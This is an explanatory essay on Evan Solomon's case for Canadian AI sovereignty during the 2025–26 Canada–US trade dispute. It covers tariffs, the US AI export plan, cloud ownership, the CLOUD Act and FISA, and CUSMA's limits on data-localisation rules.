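# Evan Solomon's case for Canadian AI sovereignty during the 2025 Canada–US trade dispute

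## Why did AI become a question of Canadian sovereignty in 2025?

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a country controls, though people disagree about whether the country must control the data, the computers, the models, or the companies behind them. The Canadian government had already used the word "sovereign" in the name of a computing programme in 2024, but it had no AI minister until May 2025, when Prime Minister Mark Carney created the post of Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation and appointed Evan Solomon. By then Canada was a few months into a trade war with the United States, where most of the companies that supply Canada's digital services are based. Solomon argued that Canada should control its sensitive data, own more of its AI companies and computing capacity, and depend less on American firms.

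Solomon came to the job from journalism, having hosted political programmes on CBC and CTV. From 2022 he was publisher of GZERO Media, a New York news outlet owned by the political-risk firm Eurasia Group. He left in March 2025 to run for the Liberals, won Toronto Centre on 28 April and took office on 13 May. He is also the minister responsible for the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario, which lends to manufacturers in a region that the tariffs hit hard. In a May 2026 interview for Sarnia News Today's *MP Solomon talks tariffs, business, and AI during stop in Sarnia*, he called southwestern Ontario the front line of the trade war. He said one company there had seen its tariff on a single good rise from $1,500 to $15,000 after the US began charging duty on a product's whole value instead of its metal content.

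Canada relied on American technology long before the trade dispute. Guillaume Beaumier, a political scientist in Quebec, described this history in the magazine Policy Options early in Carney's government. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013, some governments restricted US digital services. Canada mostly didn't, and at times it pushed for closer integration. The services were good, and the United States, which could spy through them or switch them off, was an ally. Beaumier thought the second Trump administration had undermined this reasoning by threatening to cut Canada out of intelligence sharing and talking of annexation.

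### The tariffs and Canada's concessions

Trump used a statute on national emergencies to order the first tariffs on Canadian goods in February 2025, citing border security. Collection began in March, at 25% on most imports and 10% on energy and potash, according to Legis1, a site that summarises congressional research. On 7 March the administration exempted goods that qualify under CUSMA, the Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement, which has limited the damage more than anything else.

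It gave much less protection from a second set of duties, which the administration imposed industry by industry on national-security grounds. Steel and aluminum came first, at 25% in March and 50% from June. Autos followed at 25% in April, and copper in August.

On 1 August the United States raised its emergency tariff from 25% to 35%, again only on goods outside CUSMA. Carney (2025), in *Statement by Prime Minister Carney on Canada-U.S. trade*, called the increase disappointing and objected to the stated reason, fentanyl trafficking, because Canada accounts for about 1% of US fentanyl imports. He added that Canada still faced one of the lowest average American tariff rates of any trading partner. Most trade remained tariff-free, but lumber, steel, aluminum and cars were hit hard. In the Sarnia interview a year later, Solomon said that 85% of the economy was free of tariffs and 15% was "getting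 hammered".

Ottawa made concessions during the same months. CP24, a Toronto news channel, listed a $1.3-billion border plan, the appointment of a "fentanyl czar" and an earlier date for meeting Canada's NATO spending commitments. Two other concessions did the government more political damage. In June it dropped the digital services tax, which Trump had fiercely opposed. The tax was a levy on the Canadian revenue of large online companies, most of them American. On 22 August, Carney announced that Canada would lift most of its counter-tariffs on American goods by removing those on goods covered by CUSMA.

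Solomon defended the government on CTV's *Power Play* on 2 September 2025. "First of all, there's no capitulation," he told the host, Vassy Kapelos, and he described the policy as an attempt "to match exactly what the Americans have done". That is a fair description for CUSMA goods, which both countries now exempted, but not for steel and aluminum, on which the American tariff was 50% and the Canadian one 25%. Kapelos asked whether voters might see the policy as "elbows down", a play on the hockey phrase the Liberals had campaigned on, and Solomon replied that the negotiation was too complicated for the slogan. CP24's account of the interview includes no comment from him on the digital services tax, the concession closest to his portfolio.

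The trade war first visibly changed Canadian digital policy when Canada withdrew its tax on digital companies in the middle of tariff talks. Beaumier had noted Trump's threat of tariffs against countries that tax American digital companies. The Dais, a Canadian think tank, called this "trade extortion" in *America's AI Action Plan is the latest wake-up call on digital sovereignty*. The term is strong for a concession in a negotiation, particularly over a tax that fell mainly on the other side's firms. But the episode fits the ordinary definition of a digital sovereignty problem, in which a country cannot govern its digital systems without giving way to foreign pressure.

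The dispute has since got worse. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency statute gives the president no power to impose tariffs. The ruling ended the 35% rate but left the industry duties in place. Talks on a wider settlement collapsed on 21 August 2026, and the next day the US put 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. Canada announced matching tariffs, to start on 8 September. Gillies (2026) reported in *Carney warned about economic coercion* that Carney said Washington had introduced last-minute language restricting Canada's trade deals with other countries, and called this "a question of sovereignty". The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, blamed new Canadian demands. The new duties covered only about 5% of Canada's goods exports to the US, according to DW's *Tariffs spat* (2026). Percival (2026) reported in *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within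 two weeks* that at the start of December Ottawa was hoping for a preliminary deal around the G20 summit of 14–15 December. The US had threatened to double the auto tariff to 50% on 1 January.

The American demands that Canadian officials complained about in August 2026 concerned China, third-country trade deals and rules on French-language film and television. AI is not among them in either report. The commentator and communications adviser McLellan (2026) predicted in *The trade war raises the stakes for Canada's AI sovereignty* that the rupture would make calls for AI and data sovereignty louder.

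### Washington's plan to export the "full AI technology stack"

On 23 July 2025, nine days before the 35% tariff, the Trump administration published its national AI policy, *America's AI Action Plan*. Two of its three parts are domestic and call for less regulation and for more data centres, chip factories and electricity. In the third, the administration proposes to export the "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". Its stated worry is that if American companies leave foreign demand unmet, other countries will buy from America's rivals, chiefly China, and come to depend on them.

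The Biden administration had tried to protect the American lead mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips, as CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, observed. Trump dropped that administration's last set of rules, which had annoyed allies, and tried to protect the lead through sales abroad instead.

An executive order issued the same day, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), set out how the government would promote these exports. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start a programme and invite bids from groups of companies. Each bid had to cover the whole technology stack: chips and servers, storage, cloud services and networking, data pipelines, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as healthcare or education. Bidders had to name their target countries and explain who would build, own and operate the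 data centres. The winners would get priority access to federal support, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. The order, which came weeks after Canada gave up its digital services tax, also made the Secretary of State responsible for analysing foreign "regulatory measures that may impede the competitiveness of United States offerings".

The plan also brings tariffs, which were hurting Ontario's steel mills, into AI policy. The administration wants allies to follow American export controls and not to "backfill", or sell to adversaries what American firms may not. If allies backfill, the plan recommends using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. These measures concern sales to countries like China and would not threaten a Canadian company building its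 own language model.

Hemmadi (2025), in *Trump lays out agenda for U.S. to win AI race*, noted that the administration named no target countries, so the plan was not aimed at Canada in particular. Analysts still read it as a challenge to any ally with its own AI ambitions. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) compared the offer to the long dominance of Microsoft Office, because partners would build on American systems until leaving became impractical. Chatham House listed Canada among the places that had made "big commitments and small moves" to reduce their dependence, and thought the plan implied that a sovereign AI effort was unrealistic for them.

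In *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, a collection of comments by Brookings scholars (Friedler et al., 2025), Cameron Kerry thought the policy could be self-defeating. He argued that serious advocates of technological sovereignty accept that they can't do without the United States, but want to choose strategic areas where they will rely on themselves. In his view, an all-or-nothing package makes that choice harder and adds to the worry about dependence.

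The plan warns Americans that neglected customers will turn to rivals, which doesn't support the Dais's further claim that a country that failed to go along would itself become a "rival". Kerry's "all-or-nothing" also needs qualifying, because the order sets conditions for federal promotion and doesn't stop a Canadian buyer from running Canadian models on American chips. Chatham House saw an opening in the plan's support for American open models, which other countries can modify and run on their own servers. Lock-in remains a worry, though more because of how technology markets tend to develop than because of anything the order requires.

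Solomon appears to have made no direct public response to the Action Plan. Five days after its release he gave the interview behind BNN Bloomberg's *Canada is a leader in AI research but a laggard in adoption* (2025), in which he talked mostly about Canadian businesses' slow uptake of AI, and about privacy and regulation. He said the government's imperative was "to build a sovereign and secure AI infrastructure", and spoke of a "digital backbone" of secure cloud computing and data centres, but the report includes no remark on Washington's export plans. So commentators, not Solomon, linked the Action Plan to Canadian sovereignty. American officials have denied any conflict. A year later the US Embassy in Ottawa said it supported Canada's goals and wanted more partnership, according to Global News' *U.S. says it supports Canada’s sovereign AI goals, wants more partnership*, though its briefing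 also revealed differences over trust and safety.

### How much of Canada's computing was American

Training and running AI models takes processing capacity, known as compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Most organisations rent at least some of it, along with storage and software, over the internet from cloud companies. The largest of these companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers. Their customers can grow from a few users to millions without building their own infrastructure.

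American firms hold most of the Canadian cloud market, though estimates of their share vary. Beaumier put the combined share of five American companies at 60% in January 2025. A report that Global News covered in June 2026 put Amazon at 42%, Microsoft at 31% and Google at 12%, a total of 85%. The two estimates probably define the market differently, since it is unlikely to have changed that much in under eighteen months. Office software is even more concentrated, with Microsoft holding 65% of the market and Google 28% in September 2024.

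Ownership of the buildings is quite different from the market shares. Kasonga (2025), in *American firms own nearly a third of Canada’s data centres*, reported that September that American firms owned nearly a third of the country's data centres. Canadian companies own most of the rest. But a count of buildings gives an old telecom facility the same weight as a hyperscaler's campus. The Logic tried to find every data centre in the country and concluded that many of the 309 on its list were legacy sites, set up to store data or connect phone networks. Market shares are a better guide for AI because they track whose services Canadians use.

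Canada's total data-centre capacity was small as well. BLG (2026), a Canadian law firm, put live capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in September 2025, against 40.6 gigawatts in the United States a few months later. The US therefore had 29 times Canada's capacity, with an economy roughly ten times the size. Beaumier and Hubert Cadieux, in a later and slightly more encouraging article for Policy Options, reported that the hyperscalers ran nine cloud regions (clusters of data centres serving one area) in Canada in 2025, which ranked it eighth of 47 countries. However, only one of the nine had Nvidia's latest chips, compared with 18 regions in the US. Beaumier and Cadieux also found nine Canadian data centres with 200 megawatts of power, their benchmark for training the newest models. Together these would have 1.8 gigawatts, more than BLG's total for the whole country, so they presumably include capacity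 that was not yet running.

These figures don't show who controls a given piece of data. Data residency means keeping data on machines inside the country, whoever owns them, so an Amazon data centre in Montreal can provide it. A sovereign cloud is rented computing meant to prevent foreign governments from reaching the data or cutting off the service. Beaumier and Cadieux argue that residency alone prevents neither, because American companies remain subject to American law wherever their servers are, including the CLOUD Act on access to data. They illustrate the danger of a cut-off with the Amsterdam Trade Bank, which went bankrupt after sanctions over the war in Ukraine.

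Canada has limited freedom to pass even a data residency law. In CUSMA, it agreed not to require companies to store Canadian data in Canada, and in 2025 it was relying on the same treaty to keep most of its exports free of tariffs.

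## What did Solomon mean by sovereign AI?

Solomon used "sovereign AI" to cover legal control of data, Canadian ownership and domestic computing capacity, but he doesn't seem to have formally defined the term in 2025. In October he told reporters that the government was still working out what "sovereignty" meant, according to BetaKit's *AI minister won’t rule out American involvement in Canada’s “sovereign” cloud*. His speeches and interviews are therefore the best guide to his meaning, though their emphasis shifted several times.

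### June to November 2025

Solomon's first speech as minister, on 10 June 2025 at an Ottawa event organised by the think tank Canada 2020, was mostly about economic growth. He named four priorities, which BetaKit's *AI minister wary of overdoing regulation* listed as scaling up the AI industry, getting people to adopt the technology, building trust in it and, last, sovereignty. He said that supporting companies like Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models for businesses, meant using government to "champion our champions", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025). Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says*, explained that a federal contract was supposed to give a start-up credibility, which would help it raise money from investors around the world.

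The earliest report of Solomon's favourite slogan, "Sovereignty is not solitude," is from a 23 June interview in *Canada looks to UAE and Saudi Arabia as it chases AI investment* (Hemmadi, 2025). He was explaining why a government that wanted sovereign AI was talking to two Gulf monarchies about paying for it. A one-gigawatt data centre could cost US$20 billion by OpenAI's estimate, and he said Canada had to look for "pockets of capital" abroad. He also defended federal support for Cohere, which was going to spend the money at a data centre that the American company CoreWeave was building with American chips. He said Cohere's headquarters and intellectual property were in Canada, as were many of its workers and investors.

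He repeated the slogan at Toronto Tech Week a few days later. "It's very difficult to make every part of that stack Canadian," he said in the interview for BetaKit's *“Light, tight, right” regulation*. So the slogan began as an admission that Canada needed foreign money and hardware.

He was blunter in *I was such a nerd*, an interview in Toronto Life's August issue. He said Canada had been "a farm team for the US" (a team that develops players for a club in a bigger league) because its best minds couldn't get funding at home and left. He also said that American giants like Meta owned most of the data centres in Canada and the data in them. His claim about the centres was wrong by number of buildings, though American firms did dominate the cloud market.

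On 8 September Solomon spoke at Amii, the national AI institute in Edmonton. He described domestic strength in terms of cloud storage, privacy protection and local processing power, which would make the economy "more resilient and less reliant" on outside forces, according to Amii's *Canadian AI at a “hinge moment of history”* (2025).

Sovereignty moved to the top of Solomon's agenda on 24 September at ALL IN, an annual AI conference in Montreal. He called digital sovereignty "the most pressing policy and democratic issue of our time", a phrase that first appeared in reports from that day, including Global News' *Ottawa planning ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, minister says* (2025). He said Canada needed a digital economy "that someone else can't decide to turn off", and announced a task force with 30 days to advise on a new national strategy. Two days later he addressed the Empire Club in Toronto,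 where the advertised theme was the "capacity, sovereignty, and global partnerships" Canada would need, according to Empire Club of Canada's *The Honourable Evan Solomon* (2025).

Less than six weeks after ALL IN, Solomon gave sovereignty a lower priority. At The Logic Summit in Toronto on 3 November, he repeated that he didn't want Canada to be a farm team, but said it was more important for Canadian people and businesses to start using AI. The headline of Reevely (2025), *AI adoption is just as important as AI sovereignty, Solomon says*, is slightly milder than the article because it treats adoption and sovereignty as equally important.

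These goals can conflict, because a business that wants to adopt AI quickly will often find an American product the easiest to buy. Solomon himself told Maclean's, in *Evan Solomon Is the Opposite of an AI Doomer*, that he had prepared for a briefing on a Canadian privacy bill by uploading the bill to Google's NotebookLM and listening to the resulting podcast in the car. Government can ease the conflict by buying Canadian tools for its own staff, as he proposed, but a dentist or a trucking company would still face the same choice.

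### Three aims under one word

Solomon described legal control of sensitive data, by which he meant health, financial and personal information, as a "core principle" of the government. He gave two reasons for wanting this data under Canadian law. First, Canadians were worried about what AI would do with it, and he thought they wouldn't use tools they didn't trust. Second, foreign law could apply to it. According to BetaKit's *Canada will update AI strategy a year ahead of schedule* (2025), he told journalists at ALL IN that Canadians were concerned about the CLOUD Act, which applies to data that American companies hold abroad. He said digital sovereignty involved data being "free from coercion".

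Solomon's case for Canadian ownership was about jobs and wealth. He compared losing intellectual property to "giving away oil". At ALL IN he said that Canada wasn't growing companies "only to have someone buy it up and move" (also quoted in Hemmadi, 2025, *Canada launches a new task force to update its AI strategy*). This is an old Canadian complaint about "branch plants", local operations that a foreign company owns and directs. It would apply as much to a Swedish or Japanese buyer as to an American one, even if relations with Washington were excellent.

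Solomon gave the most varied reasons for domestic compute. He argued that researchers and businesses needed it to use AI at all, and that a foreign supplier could cut off a service that Canadians rented. In June he had also called sovereign computing capacity "a national security imperative".

A policy can serve one of these aims and fail another. An American cloud company's data centre in Montreal adds computing capacity in Canada, but US law can still reach the data and the profits go to the American owner. A Canadian start-up that runs its product on servers in Virginia keeps its ownership and patents in Canada but uses no computing capacity there. If a hospital stores patient records on its own machines, Canadian law governs the records, but no Canadian AI company benefits. Cohere's arrangement with CoreWeave supports a Canadian company and uses computers in Canada, but an American firm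 operates them.

Even Canadian ownership and Canadian servers together may not secure legal control. Geist (2025), a University of Ottawa law professor, warned that domestic providers can be as vulnerable to a US court order as their Silicon Valley competitors. Courts look at where a company does business, and large Canadian providers do business in the United States. A Canadian judge used the same reasoning to uphold a demand by the RCMP, the federal police, for data held by the French cloud company OVHcloud, which had a presence in Canada. Geist concluded that Canadian infrastructure has its advantages, "but digital sovereignty isn't one of them", and that the remedy starts with better privacy and data laws. His example is strong evidence against treating a server's location as proof of sovereignty, though a Canadian provider with no American business would presumably be harder for a US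 court to reach.

It is also unclear whether Solomon's sovereign AI requires Canadian chips. At ALL IN he spoke of sovereign AI "built here, located here with Canadian hardware". If "hardware" includes the processors, this contradicts what he had said in June about Cohere's American chips. One of his fellow panellists was an Nvidia vice-president. That week the Canadian telecom company Telus unveiled a site in Rimouski, Quebec, that *Canada Goes All In on AI*, an Nvidia blog post, called Canada's first "fully sovereign" AI factory. But Telus's data-centre plans rely on Nvidia hardware. In May 2026, Ivey Business School's *Canada’s AI strategy will depend on sovereignty and smart partnerships* quoted Mark Daley as saying Canada would have no "optionality on chips" for the next five years.

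### How he spoke about the United States

Solomon said little about the United States for a minister in the middle of a trade war with it. In his best-known lines at ALL IN, he referred to the party that might turn off the digital economy or buy up Canadian companies as "someone else". His strongest word was "coercion", which he applied to the CLOUD Act rather than to the US administration. The word is harsh for that law, which works through legal orders, but reasonable for the tariff threats that preceded Canada's withdrawal of its digital services tax.

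He also compared digital infrastructure to the national railway and highway that earlier generations had debated. Canadians traditionally remember the transcontinental railway as a project that held the country together against the pull of the United States, so the comparison let him appeal to that memory without mentioning the Americans. It supports only the case for domestic compute, because a railway stays where it was built regardless of who owns it, and a foreign court can't order a copy of its cargo as it could with data.

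In the Toronto Life interview, Solomon did name Trump when asked why he had gone into politics. He said it had been hard to live in the US and watch Trump "bully Canada", and that he and his wife felt they couldn't stand on the sidelines. He was more careful about naming Trump as a reason for policy. When Maclean's suggested that AI had become a race against Trump, he replied, "This isn't a race against one particular person," and talked about a worldwide political realignment and a technological disruption happening at once. His portfolio also included southern Ontario's manufacturers, which gave him an obvious reason not to provoke Washington, though he doesn't appear to have said so.

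### "Build here" or "rent": the argument in 2026

The government launched its national strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026, and sovereignty was now one of three principles, after trust and opportunity. Eleven days later, Solomon told MPs that Canada could rent infrastructure built by others, or it could build at home, create the jobs and set its own rules. The transcript, the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), also shows him still using the language of 2025. He wanted sensitive data protected from "the coercion of other laws", and he repeated that sovereignty was not solitude.

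He used much the same formula in BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon on Canada’s AI strategy, sovereignty, and social media* (2026), a podcast released on Canada Day, and made it the main message of his ALL IN speech on 16 September 2026. *Build out artificial intelligence here or ‘rent’ from neighbours, AI minister says* (Reynolds, 2026) reported the speech, but the fullest account is *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026), in French. Solomon said that if Canada didn't build, it would have to buy capacity from someone else, if it didn't innovate, it would have to rent, and if it didn't make rules, it would have to follow another country's.

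The main change since 2025 was that Solomon had come to define sovereignty as having a choice. Fortin summarised his definition as the ability to choose where data reside, which technologies Canadians use, and what infrastructure supports their researchers and companies. Solomon had spoken to the MPs of a "sovereign option" that would exist alongside foreign products, which he welcomed. This aim is more modest than owning "the tools and the rules" of the digital economy, as Global Relay's *All in AI* had paraphrased his position a year earlier. It is also more realistic, because a country can create an option without persuading most of its businesses to use it.

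Solomon's position on rules had moved in the opposite direction. In June 2025 he said Canada would not write AI rules unique to Canada, since the United States and China did not want constraints. A year later he presented Canadian-made rules as part of independence, and he tabled a new privacy bill the same day he spoke to the committee. The two positions are compatible if he meant general AI regulation in 2025 and privacy law in 2026. But when Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked whether an AI bill would accompany the strategy, Solomon answered by listing job and adoption targets.

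He had also become more selective about partners, at least in what he said. At ALL IN in 2026, he said sovereignty meant partnerships with those who share Canada's values. That fits poorly with the approach to Saudi Arabia that had prompted his remark that "sovereignty is not solitude", although he had said then that the government was engaging with its "eyes wide open".

The policy is more complicated than a choice between building and renting. Most companies rent computing and will go on doing so, and one of the programmes Solomon described to MPs subsidises small companies to rent it from Canadian suppliers. The phrase "build here" also leaves open who should build. In September 2026 the government published principles for data centres, under which projects should bring lasting local benefits, cover their own electricity costs, limit their water use, be open about their effects and offer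 strategic value to Canada. Bell, Cohere and Telus endorsed them, but so did Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so American companies evidently don't think that building here excludes them.

### Criticisms of the framing

Some critics thought Solomon and the wider Canadian debate understated the danger from the United States. An article in Policy Options in November 2025, responding to his 30-day consultation, argued that Canada's plans had to start by recognizing that the US "is becoming an authoritarian country". It cited an Ipsos poll in which 60% of Canadians said they could never trust Americans in the same way again. The Dais had made a more practical version of the argument that summer. Like Solomon, it wanted Canada to build alternatives to the American platforms, but it also wanted Canada to confront their dominance directly, through online safety and privacy laws and tougher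 enforcement against companies that abuse their position as gatekeepers.

Solomon has answered part of this. He acknowledged the risk of coercion, and in June 2026 the government introduced the privacy bill and a bill on social media safety, both of which the Dais had asked for in some form. As he described them, neither deals with the market power of the large platforms. He was also explicit that he didn't regard the United States as an adversary. "We are going to do business with the United States," he said at Web Summit Vancouver in 2026, according to Koetsier's *Canada Declares Digital Independence, But ‘Sovereignty Is Not Solitude’*. He told MPs that he was working with his American counterparts on cybersecurity for "fortress North America", and that Canada had obtained access to Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, to help protect critical infrastructure.

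The disagreement affects which remedies make sense. If the worry is ordinary dependence on a few suppliers, Canada can reduce it with better contracts and more competition, and American firms can help. If the worry is a hostile government with legal power over those firms, no contract with them will be enough. Solomon's "someone else" could mean either, which helped diplomatically but left his officials without a clear account of what they were guarding against.

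Others complained that the debate was fixated on infrastructure. A week before ALL IN 2025, Research Money, a Canadian publication on innovation policy, published *Why sovereign AI must mean more than infrastructure*. Escott (2025) called the conversation "dangerously myopic" in a Hill Times opinion piece, *Canadian AI sovereignty requires more than just servers*. He thought that spending billions on domestic data centres would not bring independence if the centres ran opaque models licensed from Silicon Valley. *Policy Framework for the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the 21st Century*, a paper from the Canadian chapter of the Internet Society, reported that participants in its roundtable warned that Canadian businesses built on American language models could "collapse like dominoes" if the suppliers restricted access.

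This is unfair to Solomon, whose speeches covered companies, intellectual property and privacy law at least as much as servers. His favourite example, Cohere, makes models. But Escott is right to ask what will run on the new machines, and "choice" doesn't settle the question, because customers may well choose American models. The media scholar Taylor Owen told a Commons committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that Canada needs both its own systems and the ability to govern the foreign ones it uses, and that "right now, we have neither".

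The consulting firm Deloitte objected to the goal itself, calling complete AI sovereignty "effectively impossible" in a policy brief because the chips, software and services behind AI come from so many countries. Solomon had conceded this point in June 2025, and Deloitte quoted his own slogan in support. The firm proposed weighing the trade-offs of each investment. Global Relay reported that Solomon described his measures at ALL IN 2025 as a digital insurance policy, which fits that approach because a sensible insurance buyer compares the premium with the likely loss.

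Solomon was slower to say where the premium was worth paying. His three tiers of data protection, mentioned at ALL IN in 2025, were a start, but they covered only data, not chips, models or companies. At the committee in June 2026, Liberal MP Dominique O'Rourke asked him how Canada should protect different types of data according to risk. He replied that the most sensitive data belonged in Canada under Canadian law, then read out a list of spending programmes.

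## Can American companies be part of a sovereign Canadian cloud?

In October 2025, Solomon gave a cautious yes when reporters in Ottawa asked whether American companies had a role in the sovereign cloud that Carney had made a national priority. "There may be room for multiple players," he said, according to BetaKit. OpenAI and Google had already shown interest. Solomon said the unfinished definition of sovereignty would have to specify what "chain of command" and "under control" meant in law. He thought there was "a lot of hype" about the CLOUD Act, though "for real reasons", and said the US government couldn't just take Canadian data because "they need judicial warrants."

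At ALL IN a few weeks earlier, he had said there would be three models of digital sovereignty, which BetaKit listed as highly secure, hybrid and publicly available. The names suggest a fully Canadian service for the most sensitive data, ordinary commercial cloud for the least sensitive, and a mixture in between. American companies could plausibly supply everything below the top tier. Whether they should depends on how well a Canadian customer can guard against both the US government reading its data and the US government cutting off its service.

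### How a CLOUD Act order works

Microsoft had argued that a US warrant for emails on a server in Ireland had no force there. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which added a short section to an older American statute on stored communications. Under that section, the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, a provider must preserve or hand over material within its "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*, explains that this test replaces one based on location. A server in Toronto therefore gives no protection if the provider's staff in Seattle can retrieve its contents.

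US investigators can serve an order on any email or cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction. This includes the American companies and, as Geist warned, can include Canadian ones that do business in the United States. Investigators serve the order on the provider rather than the hospital or bank whose data they want, and a court can forbid the provider from telling its customer.

Solomon was mostly right about warrants. American investigators normally need one to read the contents of an account, which means persuading a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. But they can get many records about the account with a court order, which has a lower standard, and basics such as names, payment details and connection times with a subpoena, which no judge has to approve. The statute's text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, mentions all three. It also requires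 a provider to preserve records for 90 days at the request of investigators seeking an order, and for another 90 if they ask again.

Canada was badly placed to benefit from providers' right to challenge disclosure orders. According to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026), an account of a Reuters report on the law, providers may ask a court to modify or quash certain orders when disclosure could violate the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The court weighs the interests of both governments, the provider's ties to the US, the importance of the evidence and whether there is a less damaging way to obtain it. A government qualifies only if it has a data-access agreement with Washington, as Britain and Australia did. Canada had been negotiating one since 2022 but still had none when Solomon spoke, so a provider holding Canadian data would have had to rely on comity, the general principle that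 courts should take account of foreign law. American judges may consider that argument but don't have to accept it.

### Why FISA weakens the point about warrants

The CLOUD Act covers criminal investigations. Intelligence agencies work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which critics of American hosting usually mention alongside it. Under Section 702 of FISA, as it stood when Solomon spoke, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence could authorise surveillance of foreigners outside the United States for up to a year at a time. A special court reviewed the programme's rules for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collected. Officials chose individual targets without needing the court's approval or having to show probable cause of a crime, and they sent American providers directives to assist. A provider could challenge a directive only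 in the same court, which works largely in secret.

Section 702 allowed the agencies to target Canadians in Canada without an individual warrant from a judge. Solomon's reassurance was therefore accurate about the law he named but incomplete about American access in general. The gap matters more for some data than for others, because agencies needed a foreign-intelligence purpose, which they would struggle to find in most people's medical files but could easily find in a Canadian trade negotiator's email.

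National Magazine's *Canada’s uncertain digital future* reports that Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified to the French Senate that the US CLOUD Act could force the company to hand over data wherever it was stored. At the June 2025 hearing, senators asked him to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened. His testimony is good evidence that Microsoft is legally exposed, since he had strong commercial reasons to play this down, but it is little help in judging how often American authorities use the power. The French government has since announced that it will stop using Zoom, Microsoft Teams and other American videoconferencing services by 2027.

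### A health record under three arrangements

Suppose a Toronto hospital keeps a patient's encrypted heart scan in a data centre in the city. In each version of this example, only the data centre's operator and the holder of the encryption keys change.

| Arrangement | Could a US order yield a readable scan? | Could Washington cut off the service? |
|---|---|---|
| US provider that holds the keys | Yes | Yes |
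| US provider, with keys that only the hospital holds | Probably not, though account records would be available | Yes |
| Canadian-owned operator with no US operations | Not by an order to the operator | Not directly, though it could restrict supplies of chips and software |

If the American provider holds the keys, encryption protects the scan from thieves, but a court could still order the provider to hand over a readable copy. The U.S. government could also stop the service, for example through sanctions or export controls, or the provider could stop it on its own. Jim Hinton, an intellectual-property lawyer, told National Magazine that Microsoft's terms of service have for years let it shut off access at any time.

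If only the hospital holds the encryption keys, the provider can hand over only encrypted data and billing and login records. This protects a scan best while it is in storage. Running an AI diagnostic tool on the provider's machines usually requires decrypting the scan there, and the hospital then depends on technical barriers to stop the provider from reading the memory of its own computers. Holding the keys also doesn't keep the service running. If the provider locks the hospital out, the hospital loses access to the encrypted scan too, unless it has kept a copy elsewhere.

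US investigators would have nobody to serve with a legal order if a cloud operator were Canadian-owned and had no American business. They would have to ask Ottawa for help under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty, and a Canadian court would decide. American agencies could still try to break into the operator's systems, as they could anywhere. The operator would also depend on American chips and probably American software. If Washington restricted supplies, it could keep its existing machines running for a while but would have trouble replacing or updating them. Few of the large Canadian providers would meet the ownership and business conditions, for the reason Geist gave.

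### What Solomon told the Senate

By 14 April 2026 Solomon had come to accept much of this. Senator Hay asked him in the Senate chamber what would protect Canadian data from laws like the CLOUD Act. He said it wasn't enough for the data centre to be in Canada, because data in an American cloud could still fall under that law, according to the Senate of Canada's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He repeated that the act required warrants but added that the data was "nonetheless, subject to foreign law". He had offered the warrant requirement as reassurance in October, but he now treated any foreign legal claim on the most sensitive data as a reason to keep it away from American companies.

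For the most sensitive "government service data", Solomon promised Canadian law, Canadian governance, infrastructure in Canada and strong technical protections. Very sensitive data would need a "fully Canadian sovereign cloud". For other data, he described "two-key security", encryption that would keep it unreadable even if American authorities invoked the CLOUD Act. He volunteered that, even so, "you might lose access to the tools to use that data."

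That is a fair description of the hybrid tier, and more candid than governments usually are about their own plans. But it did not make clear where the heart scan belonged. In 2025 Solomon had listed health data as sensitive, and he told the senators that it was "the most important data we have". But his firmest promise covered government data, and most health records are in provincial systems. When Senator Kingston asked about using health data for research and innovation, Solomon spoke of security and common standards and deferred to the health minister on how to do it.

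Don Lenihan, a Canadian writer on public policy, has objected that the hybrid tier could deepen dependence on American companies. The worry is reasonable, because two-key encryption would give cautious officials a reason to approve an American provider. Their hospital or department would then build its databases, staff training and AI tools around that provider's products, and each addition would make leaving more expensive. The hybrid tier might also become the largest, since it would hold all data too private for the public cloud but not secret enough for the Canadian one.

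How much this should count against the hybrid tier depends on the alternatives. Michael Karanicolas, a law professor at Dalhousie University, told National Magazine that Canada can't feasibly leave American technology behind and should diversify by using more open-source software and nonprofit-owned technology. Hinton called such talk "defeatist", but even he wanted Canada to build replacements before giving up its existing systems. Under either approach, Canada would rely on a mix of American and other systems for a long time. The government could limit the lock-in by requiring standard data formats, a current copy under Canadian control and a rehearsed plan for moving out. Without those conditions, Lenihan's objection seems right to me about what busy departments would do.

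### What CUSMA lets Ottawa require

Ottawa can require its own records to be stored in Canada without breaching CUSMA. The treaty's digital trade chapter doesn't apply to government procurement, or to information that a government holds or that others process on its behalf. Outside those exclusions, Article 19.12 bars Canada from requiring local storage. The government can require it for tax files, but generally not for a retailer's customer records. The exclusions probably cover a public hospital's scans, but the case for a private clinic's is weaker.

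Canada could seek an exception by arguing that a storage rule was necessary to enforce its privacy laws, or by invoking the treaty's essential security clause, which leaves much to each country's judgment. But the negotiators left out the broader exception for legitimate public policy objectives that the earlier Trans-Pacific Partnership had attached to its rule on computing facilities. Either argument would be risky to test during a trade war.

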